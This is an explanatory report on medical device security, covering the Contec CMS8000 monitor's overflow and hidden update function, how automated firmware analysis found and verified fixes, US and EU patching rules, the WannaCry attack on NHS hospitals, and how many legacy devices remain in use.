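| Buffer overflow | An attacker could take control of the monitor over the network | 9.8 | Aarno Labs, with an automated tool |
| Hidden function in the main program | Whoever controlled a certain internet address could replace the monitor's software | 7.5 | CISA's researchers |
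| Patient data sent to an outside address | Someone outside the hospital could read it | 5.9 | CISA's researchers |
| Similar hidden function in the update program | Much the same as the first hidden function | 7.5 | Claroty, a security company |

A buffer overflow happens when a program copies incoming data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to make the program run other instructions. On the CMS8000, the attacker would not have needed a password, and CISA warned that someone could attack every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. An attacker who controlled a monitor could make it show false vital signs, and staff might act on them. Neither agency knew of any attack or injury.

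The table simplifies the credits for these flaws because the sources are inconsistent. CISA's advisory credits an anonymous researcher with the first three. But CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), a fact sheet from the same day, says CISA staff discovered the hidden function after an outside researcher reported a flaw and passed on some odd network traffic. The outside researcher was presumably on the ARPA-H project, since Aarno Labs says it disclosed the overflow.

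### What the tools did and what people did

The American research company STR leads the project, called Automated Medical device Patching (AMdP). STR's award is worth up to $16 million, according to FedScoop's *ARPA-H announces up to $50 million for six health data security projects*. According to ARPA-H's project description, *AMdP*, the technology comes partly from Assured MicroPatching, a DARPA programme for repairing compiled software with very small changes.

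Three companies supplied the parts. Vector 35 makes Binary Ninja, a program that helps people read compiled software. STR makes Source Hammer, which finds flaws, and Aarno Labs makes CodeHawk, which analyses and patches firmware. DARPA (2025) also lists CodeHawk among its tools for verifying small patches.

CodeHawk found the overflow, according to Aarno Labs' *Discovery and Analysis of CVE-2024-12248*. The firmware came without source code or names for its functions and variables, so the tool first translated the machine instructions into a form it could analyse. It then flagged a place where an attacker could control how much data the program copied, and showed that nothing limited the amount.

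According to *CodeHawk Tool Suite*, the tool's public code page, CodeHawk does this with abstract interpretation, a mathematical method developed by Patrick and Radhia Cousot. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a message and copies in as many bytes as the sender specifies. A fuzzer would find the flaw by sending a long message and watching the program crash. CodeHawk calculates the range of lengths the message could have at each point in the code, without running the program. If no earlier check limits the length to 100 bytes, it reports a possible overflow.

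Because this covers every possible input, the tool can also prove that a particular copy is safe, which a fuzzer can't do. But the ranges are cautious estimates that may include values that never occur in practice, so the tool can raise false alarms.

None of this is machine learning, though Source Hammer is harder to classify because STR and its partners describe it only in general terms. They don't mention machine learning for any part of the project. The CMS8000 case is therefore evidence of what automation, rather than language models, can do with firmware.

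People still did a lot of the work. Someone has to get the firmware out of the device before any tool can read it. To examine the same monitor, Claroty's researchers bought one, opened the case, removed the memory chip and read it with a separate machine. A maker already has the firmware, but a hospital or an outside researcher often has to extract it this way. Researchers at CISA read the code and built a test network with an invented patient to see where the monitor sent its data. They found the hidden function, the part of the warning that made the news.

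CodeHawk's search for memory errors would probably not catch that function, because the code was dangerous even when it worked as its programmers had written it.

STR makes much larger claims in its press release, which is reproduced in CIO Influence's *Next Generation Cybersecurity Tools Accelerate Discovery and Remediation*. It says the tools filter out false alarms and let security teams analyse "thousands of devices" across a hospital, but it gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't say how long the CMS8000 analysis took or how many hours people spent on it. STR also estimates that American healthcare has more than 30 million legacy devices with an average of 6.2 vulnerabilities each. That would be about 186 million flaws to fix, though many would be copies of the same flaw in the same model. The work on one publicly documented monitor is promising, but it doesn't show that the tools work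 anywhere near that scale.

### Backdoor or bad design?

A *backdoor* is a way into a system that is hidden from its users. CISA used the word because the monitor contained code that could download files from a fixed internet address and replace the monitor's software with them.

CISA judged this "very unlikely" to be an ordinary update feature. The address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. An ordinary update feature checks that new files are genuine and records which version it has installed, but this did neither. It also switched on the monitor's network connection if it was off. The monitor sent unencrypted patient data to the same address.

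Claroty disagreed three days later, according to SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings*. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* reports that the address is printed in Contec's manuals and in those of companies that resell the monitor. The manuals told hospitals to assign the address to their own central monitoring computer. In a hospital that did so, the data would normally stay in the building. Contec's mistake, on this account, was to choose a public internet address instead of one reserved for internal networks. If a hospital set up its network differently, the monitors would try to connect to that address over the internet.

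Claroty also found that the update started only when someone pressed a button on the monitor while it was booting, and that no server at the address was offering files. (This was the second hidden function in the table, so the button does not settle how the first one worked.)

Claroty's explanation is more convincing, because a spy would have little reason to print the address in the manual. CISA's revised advisory also supports this explanation, since it describes the first function as starting when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu. CISA's researchers saw the monitor try to contact the university but never saw the two exchange data. But the printed address doesn't rule out that someone at Contec saw another use for the code, and CISA's advisory still uses the word "backdoor".

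The dispute matters more to governments than to hospitals, because an attacker could have exploited the design whatever Contec had intended. Claroty thought the lack of evident malice should affect how urgently hospitals responded, but it still called the repair a priority and recommended replacing the monitors unless Contec changed the firmware. In 2022, more than two years before the official warnings, Claroty's researchers had shown at a conference that they could take over a CMS8000 through this design and fake a patient's vital signs.

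### What hospitals did without a patch

No patch was available when the warnings came out. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) told hospitals to use the monitors only at the bedside, with the network cable unplugged and any wireless connection turned off. Hospitals that relied on remote monitoring had to stop using the device and find another. The FDA also asked staff to look for readings that didn't match the patient's condition.

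The FDA had authorised the monitor only with a wired connection, but knew that some units on sale had Wi-Fi or cellular connections. A hospital that thought its monitor was wired-only might therefore unplug the network cable and leave the monitor online.

CISA gave similar advice, and on February 25 it added a list of addresses for hospitals to block if they could not take the monitors off their networks. Blocking those addresses stops the monitors from reaching the outside server, but an attacker already inside the network could still exploit the overflow.

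These are compensating controls, and they work well for a monitor that staff use only at the bedside. Pulling out the cable takes a minute, but on a ward where one nurse watches a dozen patients from a central screen, someone then has to be in the room to see each patient's readings.

### The update and the proof

Contec had been working on a fix since at least November 2024.

| Date | Event | Days from the public warning |
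|---|---|---|
| November 9, 2024 | CISA receives Contec's first trial fix | 82 before |
| December 17, 2024 | CISA receives the second, version 2.0.8 | 44 before |
| January 30, 2025 | CISA and the FDA warn hospitals | – |
| March 20, 2025 | The STR team announces that it has verified Contec's fix for the overflow | 49 after |
| April 10, 2025 | The monitor's recall appears in FDA records | 70 after |
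| July 2, 2025 | The FDA announces a patch | 153 after |
| October 2, 2025 | The FDA sends Contec a warning letter, with the recall still open | 245 after |

Both trial versions still contained the hidden function. In the second, Contec had removed a line that turned on the network connection at startup, as a partial defence against the overflow. CISA found that this did not affect the hidden function, because the function could turn the connection on by itself.

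The STR team also wrote its own patches. Aarno Labs' *High-Assurance Remediation of CVE-2024-12248* describes how CodeHawk turned the firmware into readable C code, the team made the repair there, and the tool worked out the matching change to the firmware. Aarno Labs tried two repairs, one that rejected a wider range of incoming data and one that changed the monitor's behaviour as little as possible, and reports that CodeHawk proved both removed the overflow. Rejecting more data gives a wider margin of safety but could also block a message the monitor needs.

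Binary Ninja's March announcement says the team shared its patch with Contec and the regulators, but not whether Contec used it. STR argues that such precise repairs could speed up recertification, though that would depend on the rules for changing device software.

The team also used CodeHawk to check Contec's own update. Device makers normally test a fix on a limited set of cases, and hospitals have to trust the result. CodeHawk can analyse the new firmware and try to prove that no input can still cause the overflow. This avoids one weakness of the patches in DARPA's contest, which only had to prevent crashes on inputs that someone had thought of. According to the press release, CodeHawk "verified that Contec's patch fully closed the vulnerability".

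That result covers only one flaw, so firmware could pass the check and still contain the hidden function, as both of Contec's trial versions did. The check also can't show that the updated monitor still displays the right heart rate, because a reading can be wrong without a memory error. The check depends on CodeHawk translating the firmware correctly, and the company that makes CodeHawk was on the team that did the checking.

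The team announced its check more than three months before the FDA announced the patch and did not name the version it had examined, which may have been one of the trial versions. The July patch could contain the repair that CodeHawk verified, but there seems to be no published outside analysis of that release. Such an analysis would be useful because an earlier attempt to turn off the network connection missed the code that turned it back on.

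### Installing a patch that removes the network

The July patch removes the monitor's networking, so the monitor works only at the bedside, which is how the FDA told hospitals in January to use it. In a hospital that had already unplugged the network cable, the patch means nobody can undo that protection by plugging it back in. A hospital that needs central monitoring has to buy different monitors. Deleting a whole feature counted as a failure in Shen and colleagues' patching tests, but here it was a reasonable way to protect patients.

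Hospital technical staff have to email Contec for the patch and instructions. The FDA told patients, carers and clinicians not to install it themselves because it takes specialised expertise, so anyone using the monitor at home has to keep it offline or stop using it. Hospitals that can't install the patch are supposed to keep following the January advice.

The official information is easy to misread. Below the July notice, the FDA's page still has the January statement to hospital staff that no software patch is available. CISA's advisory has no entry after February 2025 and doesn't mention the patch.

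Rebranded monitors are easier to miss. The FDA names one, the Epsimed MN-120, which is a relabeled CMS8000. The July patch covers it, but its owners have to request the patch from Contec, whose name may not be on the device. A search of the hospital's inventory for "Contec" could miss it, and so could a search by the standard device identifier, because the FDA lists an identifier for the CMS8000 but none for the MN-120. Claroty's report, as republished in KBI.Media's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, refers to a list of other likely versions.

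RegDataLab's *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* lists the April recall as Class II, the middle of the FDA's three levels. A recall can mean correcting a device in place, so this one doesn't show that hospitals returned their monitors. In October the FDA criticised Contec's handling of the recall in a warning letter, *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025). Contec had not verified that customers understood what to do, and its letter to them included a paragraph that was missing from the copy it gave the FDA. Inspectors who visited the factory in June found that the company's cybersecurity plan had taken effect four days before they arrived.

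The FDA moved to stop Contec's devices at the border until the company dealt with these problems. That keeps new monitors out of the country but doesn't affect the ones already in use. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) was still citing the CMS8000 that May in a letter to the FDA about the risks of Chinese-made devices.

There seems to be no public count of how many monitors hospitals have updated, disconnected or thrown away. Contec should know who has emailed for the patch, but a request doesn't show that anyone installed it, and a hospital that disconnected its monitors in January had no need to request it.

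## US rules on who may patch a medical device and how fast

Hospitals waited 235 days between Contec's first trial fix for the CMS8000 monitor and a patch they could install. The FDA typically doesn't need to review changes made solely to strengthen security, according to its fact sheet on myths about device security. A common explanation for such waits is that the FDA must approve every change to a medical device, which MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, also lists as a myth. Federal rules still add time, mainly through the work a maker must do before releasing a patch.

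### When a software change needs clearance

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a *510(k)*, an application in which the maker shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for any later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or that greatly alters what the device is for. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) provides a series of questions that the maker answers itself. If the maker concludes that it doesn't need a new 510(k), it keeps its reasoning on file and makes the change, though an FDA inspector can later ask for the records.

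The maker first determines whether the change only strengthens security and affects nothing else. In the FDA's example, a maker finds a vulnerability during its own checks and changes the software solely to remove it. The maker's analysis shows no other effect on the device, so it records the decision and needs no new clearance.

In the contrasting example, two sets of sensors track a surgical robot's instrument, and the robot stops if they disagree by more than a set amount. The maker raises that limit to reduce false alarms. It analyzes the new limit and finds it still safe, but the change needs a new 510(k) because it loosens a control that protects patients from serious injury. The maker can't sell the changed robot until the FDA clears it.

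Some security fixes fall between these two cases because they also change something else. The maker then has to work through the remaining questions, such as whether the change creates a new risk of serious harm or affects how well the device does its medical job. Contec's patch did more than strengthen security, because it removed the monitor's networking and central monitoring with it, but it didn't necessarily need a new 510(k). In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of a brain monitor removes a measurement that doctors don't use, which creates no new risk.

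Replacing an old operating system is more likely to need FDA clearance than an ordinary patch. The FDA warns that even an upgrade can have unintended effects on the rest of a device's software, and it considers a new 510(k) likely when a change significantly rewrites the software. The common belief that patches need clearance is therefore wrong about ordinary patches, but partly true of the larger repairs that the oldest devices need.

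Small patches can also add up, because the maker has to compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, which may be many releases back. A maker that patches a device monthly for five years has to consider the combined effect of 60 patches. If AI finds more flaws and makers fix them, they will need a new 510(k) sooner, although most patches that only fix a flaw should count for little.

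### What the maker has to do without an application

A device maker has to test a patch even if it needs no clearance. Under US rules, any patch is a change to the device's design, so the maker has to check that it works, approve it and document it. If the tests give unexpected results, the maker has to reconsider whether the patch needs a new 510(k).

The FDA doesn't do this testing. It also holds the device maker responsible for software the maker bought from someone else. When Microsoft releases a Windows patch, or the maintainers of wolfSSL fix their encryption library, the device maker has to make sure the new version works safely in its product.

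How quickly a maker should act depends on the danger to patients. In *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA asks makers to consider both how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the FDA calls it "controlled", and the fix is a routine update that the maker generally doesn't have to report. Exposure of private data doesn't count as patient harm here, so the fix for a flaw that only leaks records is usually routine.

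If the risk is "uncontrolled", the maker should fix it as quickly as possible and normally has to report it to the FDA. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the reporting rule if the maker meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies temporary protections and draws up a plan for a fix.
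- Within 60 days, it tests and distributes the fix.
- It belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats to medical devices, and passes on what it tells customers.

The 60-day limit is a condition for not having to report a flaw, so a maker that takes longer has to report it but doesn't automatically break the law. The FDA can take action if the device remains dangerous. In some cases, a compensating control, such as keeping the device off the network, can be the long-term solution.

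Under the disclosure rules that Anthropic will apply from January 2027, details of a flaw may become public before a device maker releases a fix, even if the maker meets the 60-day limit. Suppose Anthropic reports a serious flaw in a shared library, and a pump maker learns of it the same day. If the library's maintainers have no patch after 30 days, Anthropic will publish the details unless it makes an exception. The pump maker could take another 30 days and still meet the FDA's conditions, and attackers would have the details throughout that time. Hospitals would then have to install the fix.

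Some devices need hardware changes as well as new software. In 2021 Fresenius Kabi, which makes infusion pumps, released new software to fix several flaws but found that about 1,200 pumps also needed hardware changes, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity*. Someone had to modify or replace each of those pumps, and writing patches faster would not have sped up that work.

### Hospitals that change a device themselves

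No general rule forbids a hospital from patching its own devices. The FDA accepts that hospitals "may need to patch or change devices" to reduce security risks, and recommends that they work closely with the maker. Working with the maker is easy when it has released a patch and the hospital only has to install it.

A hospital that uses its own patch, or one from another company, has to judge for itself whether the change affects treatment, usually without the source code or the manufacturer's test equipment. Under FDA policy on remanufacturing, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use can take on a manufacturer's legal duties. A narrow security patch may not change the device that much, but the hospital would have to be able to show that it didn't.

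If the device later injured a patient, the maker could blame the hospital's change. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that the hospital might also lose its warranty and future support. Those penalties come from the contract with the maker, so an FDA decision that the patch needed no clearance would not remove them.

A hospital that patched a device past its end of support would have no support from the maker to lose. But it would still be responsible for the patch, and it could no longer ask the maker whether the change was safe. An AI system that writes a plausible patch from the device's firmware would solve only a small part of this problem.

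### The duty to supply patches

Before 2023, the FDA relied on its general quality rules and on guidance to get device makers to patch their products. Congress then created a specific duty in section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices. The duty took effect on March 29, 2023.

Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA considers a device with a USB or serial port able to connect to the internet, even if the maker never meant it to go online, because someone could use the port to connect it.

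The maker of such a device has to give the FDA a plan for monitoring and fixing flaws, including a process for coordinated disclosure. It also has to supply patches, though the U.S. Code doesn't set a deadline in days. Patches for known flaws that are unacceptable but less urgent must come on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and those for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks must come "as soon as possible", outside that cycle.

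Device makers propose how long their regular patch cycle should be and must justify it. The FDA says a connected thermometer, for example, could have a longer cycle than a surgical robot because it may pose less danger. But it also notes that an attacker could use a seemingly harmless device to reach others on the same network. This flexibility makes sense for such different products, but it leaves hospitals with no fixed legal deadline to hold makers to.

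The agency also recommends that the plan cover how fast updates can reach devices in use. But the legal duty is to make patches available, so a maker can comply fully while thousands of its devices remain unpatched in hospitals.

Finally, the maker has to provide a *software bill of materials*, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device. If someone finds a flaw in wolfSSL or the Grassroots DICOM imaging library, for example, a hospital could use these lists to find which of its devices contain the flawed component. The law requires the maker to give the list to the government, so a hospital may have to ask for its own copy when it buys the device.

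### What changed in February 2026

The FDA reissued its main guidance on device security in early February 2026 but changed little about patching. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the reissue as the kind of revision the agency uses for minor policy changes and technical clarifications. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* that the new version replaces references to the agency's old quality rules with references to the new ones, which follow an international standard. The FDA had already added its detailed advice on section 524B in June 2025.

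The guidance isn't binding, but parts of the law behind it are enforceable. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, includes the FDA's statement that failing to keep a cyber device secure as section 524B requires is a prohibited act. This includes failing to supply patches on either timetable.

### Why most older devices fall outside

The new duties in section 524B apply to anyone who submits one of the main types of marketing application for a cyber device, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The section therefore does not cover a scanner that the FDA cleared in 2015 and whose maker has not had to apply again, even if a hospital plans to use it for another ten years.

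The FDA can still act on such devices under its older powers. According to notes to the law reproduced by CustomsMobile, section 524B doesn't reduce the agency's authority over the safety of devices cleared before December 29, 2022. The 2016 guidance also covers devices already in use. The FDA could act against Contec over its old monitor, but only after a problem had emerged, and Contec had not committed to a patching plan in advance.

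An old device comes under section 524B if its maker changes it enough to need a new application. This may discourage the repairs that would help most. For example, moving a 2012 scanner to a supported operating system might require a new 510(k), and the maker would then have to meet the new security requirements as well. Makers have an obvious incentive to avoid both by leaving the old system in place and issuing only small patches, but there is no published measure of how often they do so for this reason.

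The FDA reduces the paperwork for changes that are unlikely to affect security, such as a new material. It expects full documentation for changes that need an application and may affect security. Its examples of changes that may affect security include new encryption algorithms, new connections and a different way of delivering updates. A maker that wanted to add automatic updates to an old pump could therefore face a full security review. The agency's earlier guidance, from 2017, gave adding encryption and passcodes as an example of a change that needed no new 510(k). The two documents need not conflict, because the newer one says only that such changes "may" need an application, but a cautious maker could reasonably hesitate.

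### The Illumina settlement

The best-known penalty for poor security in medical equipment came under a different law. In July 2025, the US Justice Department announced that Illumina would pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing machines with vulnerable software between 2016 and 2023. The government alleged that the company lacked an adequate security programme and had falsely said that its software met recognised security standards. Illumina denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

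In June 2022, the FDA had warned laboratories about a vulnerability in several Illumina machines. But the settlement came from a former employee's lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it. The Justice Department did not have to show that an attacker had used the flaws.

The Illumina case gives device makers a reason to be careful about what they promise government buyers, including Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. It is weaker evidence that the government will punish slow patching, because nearly all the sales came before section 524B took effect and the central allegation was that Illumina had misled its customers. The payment was also less than 0.3% of the company's 2024 revenue of over $4 billion.

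### A deadline for hospitals

Section 524B regulates device makers. Hospitals have separate duties under the HIPAA Security Rule, which requires healthcare organisations and their contractors to protect electronic patient data. The current rule requires them to assess and reduce security risks but sets no deadline for installing patches.

In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to change that by giving hospitals 15 days to install a patch for a critical risk and 30 days for a high one. The period would start when the hospital identified the need for the patch or, if no patch existed yet, when one became available. Hospitals could use compensating controls if there was no patch or if installing it would endanger their data or systems.

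The proposal would address the step that AI patch-writing leaves unchanged. In the earlier example with faster AI tools, a hospital that met the 15-day deadline would be exposed for 14 days instead of 89. But it would not speed up a device maker that had not yet released a patch, because the hospital's deadline would not have started.

In February 2025, the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, whose members run hospital technology departments, and other healthcare groups asked the Trump administration to withdraw the proposal. They objected to its cost and the short time allowed for compliance. They also argued that it conflicted with a 2021 law that requires HHS to give organisations credit for security practices they already follow. HHS had estimated that the whole proposal, which covered much more than patching, would cost about $9 billion in the first year.

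The cost objection is serious for small hospitals. A 15-day deadline does not give them staff to test patches or spare machines to use during updates, and it could push them to install patches before testing them properly. Without a deadline, however, hospitals can more easily postpone the work every year while attacks continue.

Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) called the proposed requirements "prescriptive" and "strict", and reported that HHS planned to finish the rule in May 2026. HHS missed that date, and McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions. The July 2027 date is only an estimate, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026), and the existing rule applies until then.

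The proposal could still return in some form. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, notes that a HIPAA privacy proposal from the end of President Trump's first term lay dormant under President Biden and showed signs of revival in 2026. For now, hospitals have no fixed federal deadline for installing patches.

### The European Union

European rules treat security patches much as American ones do. Private companies called notified bodies, supervised by national authorities, assess most higher-risk devices. A maker needs a notified body's approval for changes that could affect an approved device's safety or performance. Some older devices remain on sale under the EU's previous rules, and EU guidance generally does not count a security update to them as a significant change. A significant design change can force the maker to certify the device under the new rules, which gives it a similar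 reason to avoid large repairs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of most connected products to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates, but it exempts medical devices because they have their own regulations.

### What an AI-written patch would change

The FDA and HHS seem to have issued no statement in 2026 on how device makers should handle large numbers of flaws found by AI. The news items and safety alerts on the FDA's cybersecurity page don't address the subject, although the page lists an April 2026 discussion paper by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, on device security and evolving technologies. Makers therefore have to apply the existing rules, which depend on what a patch does to the device and make no exception for patches written by AI.

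| Cause of delay | Where it comes from | Effect of an AI-written patch |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | Law, for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Little, though a patch with side effects may need clearance |
| Testing and documentation | Law, and the need to protect patients | AI can help with the tests, but the maker remains responsible |
| No patch for an old device | Mostly cost, because section 524B rarely applies | Cheaper patches may persuade some makers to act |
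| Waiting for the maker's permission | Contracts and fear of liability | None |
| Installation | Staff, money and time when the device is not in use | None |

The quality of the patch affects how much time the maker saves. If a maker found that a scanner patch altered the image, as the libavif patch in Zhang and colleagues' study did, the maker could no longer say the change only strengthened security. It would have to correct the patch or work through the rest of the FDA's questions. Very small repairs, like the ones Aarno Labs made to the Contec firmware, fit the rules better because the maker has less to check.

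Cheaper patch-writing could matter most for devices whose makers have stopped updating them to save money. But the maker would still have to pay people to review the patch and test it on the actual equipment. If it no longer sells the device, it would have little prospect of earning back what it spends on the patch.

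## WannaCry and the hospital machines that still run unsupported software

On May 12, 2017, ransomware called WannaCry locked computers in hospitals and doctors' surgeries across England. On March 14, 59 days earlier, Microsoft had released the patch that would have stopped it. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, but nobody had installed the patch on them. Even so, people often remember the attack as a result of running old Windows.

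### What the attack did

WannaCry was a worm, so it could spread from one computer to another by itself, using a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and did not specifically target the National Health Service (NHS). Two official reviews describe what happened in England: *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, and *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018) by Smart, the chief information officer for England's health and care system.

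| Effect in England | Number |
|---|---|
| NHS trusts affected (trusts run hospitals, ambulances and similar services) | At least 80 of 236 |
| – infected and locked out of devices | 34 |
| – not infected but disrupted | 46 |
| Family doctors' practices infected | 595 of 7,454 |
| Appointments known to have been cancelled | 6,912 |
| Estimated total of cancelled appointments | 19,494 |
| Urgent cancer referrals cancelled | At least 139 |
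| Scanners and other diagnostic machines infected | 1,220, about 1% |

The higher appointment figure is an estimate because NHS England counted only first appointments and added follow-ups at the usual rate. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but the reviews relied on reports from trusts, which could have missed a death that nobody connected to the outage. The damage would probably have been worse if Marcus Hutchins had not found a way to switch the worm off that evening.

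### The step that failed

NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT, told the National Audit Office that most infected devices ran Windows 7 without the March patch. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Neither review gives exact shares.

More than 90% of NHS devices used Windows 7 at the time, and about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still used XP. Windows 7 was so common that it would have accounted for most infections even if each XP machine had been at greater risk. The reviews therefore can't show which system was more dangerous to run, but they show that removing every XP machine would have left most of the problem.

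Smart writes that none of the 80 affected organisations had applied the patch, but the evidence he cites covers only the 34 that were infected. Some of the other 46 may have patched their machines and shut systems down as a precaution.

NHS Digital had told trusts in March and again in late April to install the patch. It had no power to make them, and the Department of Health had no formal way to find out which trusts had installed it. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and all had failed.

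The first four of the six steps from a flaw to a protected machine were complete by March 14, but installation failed. An AI system that wrote the patch in 45 minutes would not have helped the Windows 7 machines, because their patch had already been available for two months before the attack. A hospital that took 90 days to install patches, like the one in the earlier example, would have finished on June 12, a month after the attack.

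Microsoft, however, had stopped releasing patches for the XP machines. It issued one immediately after the attack, so the obstacle seems to have been its support policy rather than the difficulty of writing a fix.

Installation can go much faster in an emergency. By May 17, five days after the attack, engineers had reinstalled and patched the systems at 95% of the infected doctors' practices, and they finished the rest two days later. They had to visit many of the practices in person.

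Medical equipment was harder to fix. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in, and trusts could not update them because the vendors managed the software. NHS England and NHS Digital said support from those vendors was often poor. The count of 1,220 infected machines leaves out those that trusts disconnected to protect them. A scanner could work normally while doctors elsewhere in the hospital could not see its images.

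The share of NHS devices running Windows XP fell from 18% to 1.8% in the year and a half to January 2018. Trusts also had to confirm within 48 hours of a serious alert that they had a plan to deal with it. This let national officials see which trusts had no plan, although having one didn't mean that a trust's machines were protected.

### The end of support for Windows 10

The same problem returns each time Microsoft retires a version of Windows. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. Computers running it still work, but they no longer get free security updates, and many older ones can't run Windows 11. A hospital can buy new computers, pay Microsoft for extra updates, or protect the old computers in other ways.

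Microsoft also makes "long-term servicing" editions of Windows for machines that do one job for many years, such as cash machines and medical devices. These editions get security fixes but few new features.

| Version of Windows 10 | Microsoft's security updates end |
|---|---|
| Ordinary editions | October 2025 |
| Ordinary editions with paid extension | October 2028 at the latest |
| Enterprise, long-term 2021 edition | January 2027 |
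| Enterprise, long-term 2019 edition | January 2029 |
| IoT Enterprise (for devices), long-term 2021 edition | January 2032 |

The paid extension has a list price of $61 per computer for the first year, and the price doubles each year after that. For a hospital with 5,000 old computers, that comes to $305,000 in the first year and about $2.1 million over three years. After that, the hospital still has to replace the computers. The British government paid for an extra year of XP support, which ended in April 2015. When WannaCry hit two years later, about 5% of the NHS's equipment was still running XP.

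A hospital needs to know the exact edition of Windows on each medical device. An inventory that lists a scanner as "Windows 10" doesn't show whether Microsoft's support ended in 2025 or will last until 2032. The device maker chose the edition, and the hospital usually can't switch to another. Even while Microsoft supports that edition, the device maker has to test and approve each update before it goes on the scanner.

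### How many old devices there are

Nobody has a good count of legacy devices. In November 2023 Jessica Wilkerson, a senior cybersecurity adviser at the FDA, said it was "very difficult to answer" how many there are, where they are, how old they are or how vulnerable they are. The information is scattered among hospitals, clinics and patients' homes. Al-Faruque (2023), in *Legacy devices report highlights need for data to support future policies*, quotes her on a study MITRE did for the FDA, which mainly called for better data. Her remark is a good reason to treat STR's estimate of 30 million legacy devices with caution.

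Wilkerson also used the international definition of a *legacy device* as one that nobody can reasonably protect against current threats, whatever its age. Survey writers tend to ask about end of support instead, because it has a date. But a device might become impossible to protect before that date, or remain safe enough after it on an isolated network.

RunSafe Security, which sells software to protect devices from exploitation, ran the most recent survey. It questioned 551 people involved in buying medical devices in the United States, Britain and Germany. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Frequency and Severity of Hacks of Medical Devices Increasing*, 28% said they operate devices past end of support, and 44% said they run end-of-support devices with known, unpatched flaws.

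Those two figures can't both be shares of all 551 people, because everyone in the second group must also be in the first. If the 44% refers only to people who have such devices, it comes to about 12% of the whole sample. The 44% may also come from a differently worded question. Either way, these are percentages of people, not devices, and people who buy equipment may not know which devices on the wards are unpatched.

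Security companies that scan hospital networks can count devices directly. In March 2024, Claroty found that 23% of the medical devices it studied had at least one flaw that attackers were known to have used, according to Healthcare Brew's *How healthcare IT pros plan for exploits and unpatched devices* (2024). A promotional article in HIT Consultant (2026) puts the figure at about 8% of more than 1.5 million devices connected to patients. The two figures probably cover different equipment. An infusion pump runs much simpler software than the Windows workstation that controls a scanner, and has fewer known flaws.

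### Where the figures of 491 days, 53% and 96% come from

Three other figures recur in writing about hospital security: critical updates take 491 days to reach hospital equipment, 53% of the equipment has critical flaws, and 96% of hospitals own some of it. The medical technology company Siemens Healthineers used all three in June 2026 when it announced a contract with ARPA-H (Hodson, 2026, *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract*).

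Siemens, which has an ARPA-H contract, cites IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) for the 491 days, an essay in which the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes public spending on AI for cyber defence. Brundage links to slides from a 2024 ARPA-H event. ARPA-H's Jennifer Roberts also gave the figure at a conference in 2025, and CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025) reports that she was citing "industry data", without saying whose. The citations therefore lead back to ARPA-H, whose own source isn't public.

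Roberts described the 491 days as the average time between a patch becoming available and its deployment in hospitals, so the time the maker takes to write the patch would be extra. In August 2025 Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, compared that average with 60 to 90 days in most other industries, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. There seems to be no published account of which hospitals or machines the average covers, or how it treats patches that were never installed. A few patches installed very late could also raise the average a lot, so the typical wait may be shorter.

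Better-documented patching times are shorter but still long. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites NHS Digital guidance that patching a medical device can take three months from the day a patch is available. The HIPAA Journal reports that healthcare clients of Cobalt, a company hired to break into systems and report their weaknesses, took a median of 58 days to fix serious findings. Yet Cobalt's own *Healthcare industry takes 8 months to resolve half of serious vulnerabilities* (2025) gives a much longer time in its title. The median presumably includes only findings that clients fixed, while the eight months also takes account of those still open. Quoting only the 58 days would make hospitals look much faster than they are. Many of Cobalt's findings will also be in websites and office systems, which are easier to fix than a scanner.

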